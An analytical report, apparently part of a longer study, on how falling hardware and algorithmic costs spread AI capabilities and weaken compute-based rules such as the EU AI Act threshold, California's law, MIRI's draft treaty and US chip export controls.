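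If the computing needed for a capability falls by a factor of three each year while hardware price-performance doubles every 2.46 years, the cost falls by a factor of four each year. A $42 million capability would then cost $1 million after 2.7 years, instead of 13 years with hardware improvement alone. Using the slowest of the three hardware trends rather than the fastest would lengthen the wait by only five months, compared with almost 11 years if only hardware improved.

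A common estimate of the efficiency gain is threefold a year, but published figures vary widely. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching the accuracy of AlexNet, a landmark 2012 program for recognising objects in photographs, took 44 times fewer operations by 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and others found in 2024 that the computing needed for the main stage of training fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. That figure leaves out later stages, such as training a model to reason step by step.

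Comparing models across many years is difficult because the tests keep changing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale, using the formula:

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the difficulty of the test. The slope reflects how much the questions in a test vary in difficulty. Because some models took both easy and hard tests, the scale can rank two models that never took the same test.

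Ho and colleagues then treat capability as rising with the logarithm of training compute, plus a term for the quality of the methods, and they count growth in that term as algorithmic progress. Their estimates of this progress are higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them. The weak point is the assumed effect of extra compute, which they estimate from only 12 models in Meta's Llama series.

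Ho and colleagues also checked the result more directly, by measuring how much less computing later models needed to reach the same level. The reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold, but they consider this check unreliable because it uses little data. A similar method, applied to a larger set of models from 2023 to 2025, gives even faster progress. For each level of a combined index of ten tests, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less computing than any earlier model. The median reduction across levels is 16-fold a year, and a weighted average is 57-fold.

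| Yearly fall in computing needed | Basis | Wait for a $42 million capability to cost $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 4.5 years |
| 3-fold | Main training stage of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 years |
| 10-fold | Ho and colleagues' direct check, median | 17 months |
| 16-fold | Language models, 2023–2025, median | 15 months |
| 57-fold | Language models, 2023–2025, weighted average | 10 months |

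### Why the efficiency estimates differ

The direct method depends heavily on which model first reached each level. Epoch AI publishes estimates of models' training compute and their scores on its Capabilities Index, which uses the same approach as Ho and colleagues. Three pairs of models in this data show the problem.

| Earlier model (index score) | Later model (index score) | Time between releases | Reduction in training compute |
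|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (126) | DeepSeek-V3 (133) | 21 months | 6-fold |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (142) | 3 months | 8-fold |
| Grok 4 (147) | Kimi K2.5 (148) | 7 months | 86-fold |

The pair that starts with GPT-4 implies a reduction of about 2.8-fold a year, which is a slight underestimate because DeepSeek-V3 scored higher. The other two pairs would imply thousandfold reductions every year, too fast to be believable as scientific progress. They mostly reflect differences between developers at about the same time. xAI seems to have used far more computing on Grok 4 than its score required, though Epoch AI labels its estimate for that model speculative.

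Later models may also have trained on material that resembles the tests, which raises their scores more than their usefulness. Many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. This improves their scores with little extra training, but each answer costs more, so users pay for part of what developers appear to save.

Developers can also use distillation, in which a smaller model trains on answers or examples from a large model that others have already paid for. The smaller model's training compute does not include the compute used to train the large one. Estimates of how soon followers can catch up should count distillation as progress, because followers will use it whenever they can. But a developer trying to reach a new level of capability first cannot get these savings.

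For planning, a cautious assumption is that better methods cut the cost of matching an existing model threefold a year. A tenfold annual cut is plausible, but estimates of 50-fold or more are based on too few models to rely on. Even at threefold a year, better methods should cut costs much faster than better hardware does.

By the same arithmetic, $1 million is probably already enough to match GPT-4 itself, because training methods have improved since March 2023. Improvement of threefold a year would have cut the computing needed almost 60-fold by December 2026, bringing the cost down to about $700,000. Actual models are broadly consistent with this. DeepSeek-V3's final run would cost about $7 million at $3 per GPU-hour. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would cost about $2 million. It scored 62% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level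 science questions, compared with 31% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The 2.7-year wait therefore applies to a capability that costs $42 million with today's methods.

### Repeating GPT-2

OpenAI trained GPT-2, the model it announced in 2019, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. At the price of the time, $8 an hour per chip, the run cost about $43,000.

In January 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used nanochat, his open-source training program, to train a model that beat GPT-2's average score on 22 tests. The run took 3.04 hours on one server with eight H100s and cost about $73, according to his account, quoted in Willison (2026). The cost had fallen almost 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. Apidog, a software company, later reported a record of 1.65 hours. At the same hourly price, that run would cost about $40, bringing the total fall to more than a thousandfold.

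Cheaper hardware explains only part of the fall to $73. If hardware's cost-effectiveness doubled every 2.46 years, it would have risen about sevenfold over the seven years. The remaining factor of about 80, or 1.9-fold a year, came from better training methods, better data and fuller use of the chips. One of the later speed-ups came just from switching to a better collection of text.

If the cost of training larger models also fell 2.5-fold a year, as GPT-2's did, a $42 million run would cost $1 million after about four years. That is longer than the 2.7 years above, but the rate comes from one small model. The $73 excludes the cost of developing the training method. Many of the improvements came from a separate project in which programmers competed to train a similar model as quickly as possible, and a newcomer can now copy the results for free.

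### Running a model that someone else trained

Most people who want an AI model don't need to train one. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the numbers learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, over trillions of tokens. Running a trained model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and an answer may be only a few hundred tokens long.

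Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost about $10 million at current rents. At 4 bits per parameter, the model needs about 65 gigabytes of memory to run, so it fits on a DGX Spark, the $6,995 desktop computer described earlier. Training it on that computer would take about 3,000 years, assuming 40% utilisation and the 16-bit speed estimated earlier.

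Smaller models run on gaming hardware. In 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models that fit on one high-end gaming card with the best models of any kind. The card was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which then cost less than $2,500, or its predecessor for earlier dates. The smaller models lagged by about six months on one combined index and by a little over seven on two tests of knowledge and reasoning. For example, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, one point below what OpenAI's o1 had scored the previous December. The lag was about 12 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

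Memory decides which models fit:

memory needed = parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory for the text + overhead

The RTX 5090 has 29.8 gibibytes (32 gigabytes) of memory. Epoch AI allowed 6.6 gibibytes for a text of about 8,000 tokens and 2 for overhead, which leaves room for a model with about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits each. A model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning would need about 15 gibibytes for the text, which would limit it to about 25 billion parameters. Small models are also more likely to have been tuned for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer than these figures show.

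*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) treats A100s and H100s as too expensive for small companies to own. It evaluates three gaming cards as an option for these companies, with four open-weight models of 8 to 27 billion parameters, including tests with many simultaneous requests.

The best open-weight models of any size are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found that they trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index, between January and late May 2026. It calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent leading model that was not significantly better than the best open-weight one. The lag is six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher than the leading model. Epoch AI had earlier found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

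These figures probably understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives six to seven months for cyber capabilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months for a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

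Large open-weight models need more memory than a gaming card has. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from July 2025, takes about 127 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. It could fit on two H100s, which together rent for about $6 an hour. Its training run would cost about $10 million at the same rates. A user can therefore run a model within months of the frontier for a few dollars an hour, but only as long as some developer keeps paying to train such models and publishing them.

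### The price of using the best models

Customers who use a model through its developer's website or software pay by the token. Epoch AI reports that the price per token for a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But newer models often use more tokens per answer, so a lower price per token does not guarantee a smaller bill.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) allowed for this by calculating the cost of running an entire test. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the lowest available price, with data from April 2024 to November 2025. They then estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

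| Test | Subject | Yearly fall in price for the same score | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| AIME | Competition mathematics | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32 |

The overall estimate is that prices fell by a factor of five to ten a year. The software estimate comes from only 13 observations and is consistent with no fall. The results also depend heavily on which models are included. With every open-weight model included, the price for a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, too little to distinguish from no change. Buyers who pick the best-value model at each moment have gained much more than buyers who don't.

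Part of the fall in prices came from competition. Several companies can offer the same open-weight model, which keeps profit margins low, so the model's price should follow technical costs more closely. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year on the science test and 4.7-fold a year on the mathematics test. After removing a 30% yearly fall in hardware costs, they attribute about threefold a year to better methods. This matches the usual figure for training, although it measures the computing needed to run a model.

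The cost of running the best available model has instead risen between threefold and 18-fold a year on the same tests. If the price of a unit of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The range of growth rates is very rough because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test.

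Gundlach and colleagues also estimate that about half of the progress on GPQA-Diamond was associated with higher spending per answer. Someone with a constant budget would have seen scores improve about half as fast as the headline results. Spending made much less difference on the mathematics and software tests. If the cost of the best models keeps rising, a company could use last year's best model for ordinary work and the newest one only for its most valuable tasks.

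### Beyond the computing bill

A buyer with $42 million still has to find the other things a training run needs, of which raw text is the easiest to get at this scale. A common rule for dividing a computing budget is to use about 20 tokens per parameter, which would mean about 8 trillion tokens for this run. Epoch AI estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words, so the run would need less than 2% of it. Selecting good text is much harder, and a developer also needs specialised examples, such as solved problems and expert corrections, which it may have to commission.

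Skilled staff are scarcer, and they need their own computing for experiments, so a newcomer who budgets for a single run is assuming that it will work the first time. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5's final run used less computing than GPT-4.5's, but the total for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's research computing would cost about $9 billion in 2025.

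The chips must also be in one place, with fast links between them, because they repeatedly exchange the corrections they calculate during training. If a poor network cuts utilisation from 40% to 20%, the cost doubles to $83 million. Using fewer chips makes the network simpler without raising the cost in the formula, but training on 640 chips would take almost two and a half years. By then, better methods would have cut the computing needed about 15-fold, assuming a threefold reduction each year.

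The full set of 6,400 chips needs about 10 megawatts, including cooling. The largest data centres use far more, but a buyer without an existing site may wait years for a grid connection. Renting avoids this wait if a provider has spare capacity.

In 2026 providers often had no GPUs available. SemiAnalysis had trouble finding even 64 H100s or H200s that spring, and this run needs a hundred times as many. A provider with a cluster that large can insist on a long contract. A one-year minimum at $3 an hour would cost $169 million, four times the price of the run, and the customer would have to use or resell the remaining nine months.

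## What cheaper computing does to rules based on computing power

Several laws use training compute, the number of operations that go into training an AI model, to decide which models need oversight, because regulators can count these operations and few developers can afford very many. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists other advantages: models trained with more compute are usually more capable, a developer can estimate the amount before training starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without disclosing the developer's methods.

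*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) says that large AI machines are hard to hide, that sellers can refuse to supply chips, and that few companies make the most advanced ones. But it predicts that progress in hardware and software will gradually weaken many rules based on computing power, because the hardware needed for a given AI capability will become less expensive.

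### Thresholds in laws and proposals

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*, including amendments up to July 2026). These developers must notify the Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and guard against cyberattacks. They can also try to show that a model above the threshold is not dangerous. The Commission uses a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

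California's law, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the count includes later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenues above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. New York's RAISE Act also targets large developers of frontier models. As a bill, it had a dollar threshold as well, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

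The strictest limits are in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on AI much smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for runs above 10²² FLOP. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site.

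The table shows the cost of reaching each threshold at $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation. The last two columns assume that computing per dollar doubles every 2.46 or 3.7 years.

| Training compute | Rule | Cost now | In ten years (2.46) | In ten years (3.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | California | $208 million | $12 million | $32 million |
| 10²⁵ | EU, high-impact model | $21 million | $1.2 million | $3.2 million |
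| 10²⁴ | MIRI draft, ban | $2.1 million | $120,000 | $320,000 |
| 10²³ | EU, general-purpose model | $210,000 | $12,000 | $32,000 |
| 10²² | MIRI draft, approval | $21,000 | $1,200 | $3,200 |

The MIRI hardware cap leaves some room for cheating. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation would take 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, so someone with a legal, unmonitored cluster could easily skip the approval step. The same cluster would take about five years to reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP.

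### More models above a fixed threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many models will have passed the EU and Californian compute thresholds by the end of each year. The table gives the median estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| End of year | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Models above 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
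| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of new models above 10²⁵ rises each year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028. A regulator that hired enough staff for the first year would soon have too few.

Kumar and Manning started with the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. They divided the training share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of all training computing power. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions.

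Cheaper hardware accounts for only part of the growth in AI computing power. In one forecast, AI computing power grows 3.4-fold a year because the number of chips grows 1.35-fold, each chip becomes 1.65 times as efficient, and the share of capacity used for AI grows 1.5-fold. If chips stopped improving and the other two trends continued, the total would still double every year. Slower hardware progress would therefore delay the increase in the number of regulated models but not stop it.

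The forecast's intervals contain all the actual counts for 2020 to 2023, but this is a weak test because the model was fitted to those same years. Epoch AI's separate extrapolation of about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027 is better support, since it falls within the forecast's range. The counts could still be too low because the underlying database includes only notable models. They could also overstate a regulator's workload, because EU law does not cover models available only outside the EU.

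### The same capability with less computing

Better methods also let developers build more capable models below a fixed threshold. If methods become three times as efficient each year, a developer could next year match a model that takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today without exceeding California's threshold.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes faster ways to get under a threshold. Developers can train a small model on the answers of a large one, or fine-tune an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the original training compute. They can also let a finished model do more computing for each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this extra computing threatens the whole approach of setting thresholds, because a model below the threshold might perform like one above it. If a rule counted computing during use, whether it covered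 a model would depend on what each customer did with it. Extra computing helps only up to a point, though, and a model at GPT-4's level might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times as much.

Falling hardware prices make such heavy use affordable to more people, but the rest of this problem comes from better methods. Hardware progress matters little here, as the MIRI cap shows. Scher and colleagues note that if methods improve threefold a year, inspectors have to watch clusters a third as large each year to prevent the same capability. At that rate, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to less than one in under three years. After five years it would be about 65 teraFLOP/s at 16 bits, which the RTX 5090 gaming card already exceeds.

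The hardware for a cluster at that limit would cost about $500 after five years if computing per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, and about $2,000 if hardware stopped improving. Many households could afford either price.

### Enforcing a long pause

Critics of an indefinite pause in AI development argue that falling computing costs would make the pause steadily harder to enforce. Countries already compete to become tax havens, and the country that broke a pause could gain far more. Training human-level AI might also require only a modest amount of computing. Open Philanthropy estimates that the human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At that rate, it does about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years. If developers eventually learned to train human-level AI with that much computing, a training run would cost about $2 million at today's prices. Nobody knows whether they could, since a brain's lifetime of activity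 may be a poor guide to the computing needed to train an AI model.

The critics add that hardware progress could undo the effect of a ban on chips. If a ban made chips 11 times as expensive, prices would eventually return to their previous level as long as technology kept improving at its old pace. This would take eight and a half years if computing power per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or 13 years if it doubled every 3.7 years.

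But a ban strict enough to raise prices that much would probably slow the technology too. Chip companies would lose their largest customers and much of the money for new designs and factories. The argument that progress erodes the rules is stronger for methods than for hardware, because small groups can find better methods with little equipment and share them as text. Stopping them from doing so would mean policing ordinary communication between researchers. The critics conclude that a pause lasting more than a few decades would plausibly need a worldwide police state.

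Scher and colleagues also expect consumer computers to become dangerous eventually if methods keep improving, and doubt that anyone could monitor them all. Their draft therefore restricts AI research as well as hardware. They think governments could enforce the research limits through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They argue for acting before more hardware spreads. The main disagreement is whether governments can restrict research for decades without intolerable surveillance.

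Lifting a pause could be risky too. If hardware kept improving during a ten-year pause, a dollar might buy 17 times as much computing at the end as at the start. Developers could use the whole gain at once when the pause ended, and governments that foresaw this might keep extending it.

### Time to prepare

Cheaper computing spreads existing capabilities, but it also helps the richest developers reach new ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, call these the access effect and the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which let many more people do it. Someone spending $1,000 in 2021 could train a better one.

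Everyone benefits from better hardware and methods, so a developer with a larger budget stays ahead and usually discovers dangerous capabilities first. Governments then have some time before others can reproduce those capabilities. The earlier formula for waiting shows how long this would take a developer with a constant budget, if the leader's spending is used as the bill.

Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on a new capability and a follower has $10 million. If costs fall fourfold a year, the follower needs 3.3 years to match it. If hardware stopped improving and methods alone cut costs threefold a year, the follower would need 4.2 years. A hardware slowdown would therefore give governments about ten extra months.

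Rising budgets lengthen the delay before new capabilities spread. If leaders' spending grows 1.9-fold each year, as it has on the largest machines, the delay grows by five or six months a year. Pilz, Heim and Brown suggest using this time to test the leading models, share information about risks and build defences. For example, a company could use its best model to find and fix software flaws before people can use weaker models to exploit them.

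The delay disappears if the leader publishes its model's parameters or someone steals them. The best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026, so the time to prepare may be far shorter than the formula implies.

Leaders also lose their advantage when there is little room left to improve at a task. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing. In biology a lead may not help, because even a very capable model may not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. Some biological models also need very little computing. Pilz, Heim and Brown estimate that the protein-structure program AlphaFold needed 10²⁰ FLOP, which would cost about $200 at current rental prices and is far below every threshold in the table.

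### Moving or replacing the threshold

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10²⁵ FLOP as an initial threshold, set when a handful of companies were developing models of that scale. The AI Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency."

Heim and Koessler argue that better training methods and cheaper hardware have different effects on a compute threshold. Better methods make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more capable, so a regulator concerned with a fixed level of danger may have to lower the threshold. Cheaper hardware doesn't change how dangerous that model is, but it lets more developers train one. A regulator might then raise the threshold to reduce the burden on small companies and its own staff, but would accept more risk by doing so.

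If hardware keeps improving, regulators have reason to raise the threshold even as better methods give them reason to lower it. If hardware progress slows, the case for raising it weakens. Heim and Koessler would also raise the threshold if tests showed that the models it covers are mostly harmless, or if society became better at coping with attacks.

A threshold could also move automatically with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that between 2025 and 2028, 14 to 16 new models a year would fall within a factor of ten of the largest one, with 90% intervals spanning 6 to 35. The number stays steady because the threshold rises with the frontier, and this should hold at any pace of hardware progress. But if the largest run grows fourfold a year, the threshold rises 64-fold in three years. A model dangerous enough to regulate at the start could then fall below the threshold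 without being any safer. This kind of rule is best suited to finding unfamiliar capabilities early.

SB 1047, a California bill that did not become law, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the computing cost over $100 million at market prices, according to a California Assembly analysis. At today's rental prices, 10²⁶ operations cost twice that. If computing per dollar doubles every 2.46 years, the cost would fall below $100 million in about two and a half years, and the bill would then have covered only larger training runs. A dollar threshold exempts small developers, but it also lets unregulated models become more capable as hardware gets cheaper and methods improve. If hardware stopped getting cheaper, only better methods would make them more capable.

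*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that could lower a limit on computing power as algorithms improve. California has left any changes to its rules to later legislators. The legislature finds in the law, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may become dangerous and require new legislation.

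*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes Hooker (2024), who rejects fixed thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the link between computing and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. That objection would hold even if hardware stopped improving, since new methods would still change what a given amount of computing can do.

Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what a model can do are a better guide to danger, but developers can run them only once the model exists. This is a good argument for a threshold that triggers notification and testing, but a much weaker one for the MIRI ban, which would prohibit a training run because of its size alone.

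### Controlling who can buy chips

Governments can also restrict the hardware itself. A few companies make most advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory. Scher and colleagues also propose tracking down existing chips, because a secret project could use old ones. Finding old chips would matter more if hardware progress slowed, since they would stay competitive longer. If progress continued, ordinary consumer chips would become powerful enough for work that now needs specialised ones, and a system that tracked only AI chips would miss them.

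US export controls deliberately break the link between price and access. However cheap an advanced chip becomes, a buyer in a restricted country cannot legally import it. The first version, in October 2022, covered chips that combined fast connections with a high score for total processing performance:

score = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

This is the same idea as Epoch AI's performance score. It uses the chip's best result at any number format and ignores sparsity. The H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a score of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 limit of 4,800.

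NVIDIA responded with versions of its chips with slower connections, and the US government banned those too in 2023. Rules announced in January 2025 also limited performance relative to chip area, which makes it harder to stay under the limit with a small but advanced chip. The H20 was then among the best permitted chips.

Del Sozzo and colleagues measure the gap between the best NVIDIA chip on sale in the United States and the best one NVIDIA could export by dividing the first chip's score by the second's. The B300 scores 23.6 times as high as the H20. In December 2025 the US government agreed to let approved customers buy the H200 in return for 25% of the sales, which would reduce the ratio to 3.54. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so these ratios imply scores of about 56,000 for the B300 and 2,400 for the H20.

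Part of the remaining gap comes from the B300's extra speed in 4-bit arithmetic. At 16 bits, it is only about 2.3 times as fast as the H200. The score also leaves out memory size and bandwidth.

The same gap in computing power per dollar sets a buyer back more years when hardware improves slowly. At Epoch AI's doubling time of 1.7 years for AI chips, the smaller gaps given earlier equal about four years of progress with the H20 (5.2 times) and just over two with the H200 (2.6 times). At a doubling time of 3.7 years, they equal about nine and five years.

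As chips improve, more developers can afford to cross a fixed training threshold, but under a fixed limit on chip exports, the best exportable chip falls further behind the best one on sale. The January 2025 rules held exports to a level that leading chips had passed in 2020. Governments can close that gap quickly by changing the rules, as the H200 decision shows.

These estimates assume that the controls work and that no other supplier sells comparable chips. Customers in restricted countries can rent computing abroad, and the Chinese company DeepSeek built competitive models with a few thousand H800s, a chip NVIDIA made for China with slower connections to other chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt the gap will last. They compare the controls with Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop the technology from spreading.

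Huawei's best AI chip is only slightly behind NVIDIA's H200, but Huawei's production capacity was about 5% of NVIDIA's in 2025 and will fall to about 2% in 2027, according to one forecast. If hardware progress slowed, Huawei would have more time to catch up with the best American chips, and export controls would lose much of their effect once it could make enough of its own chips.
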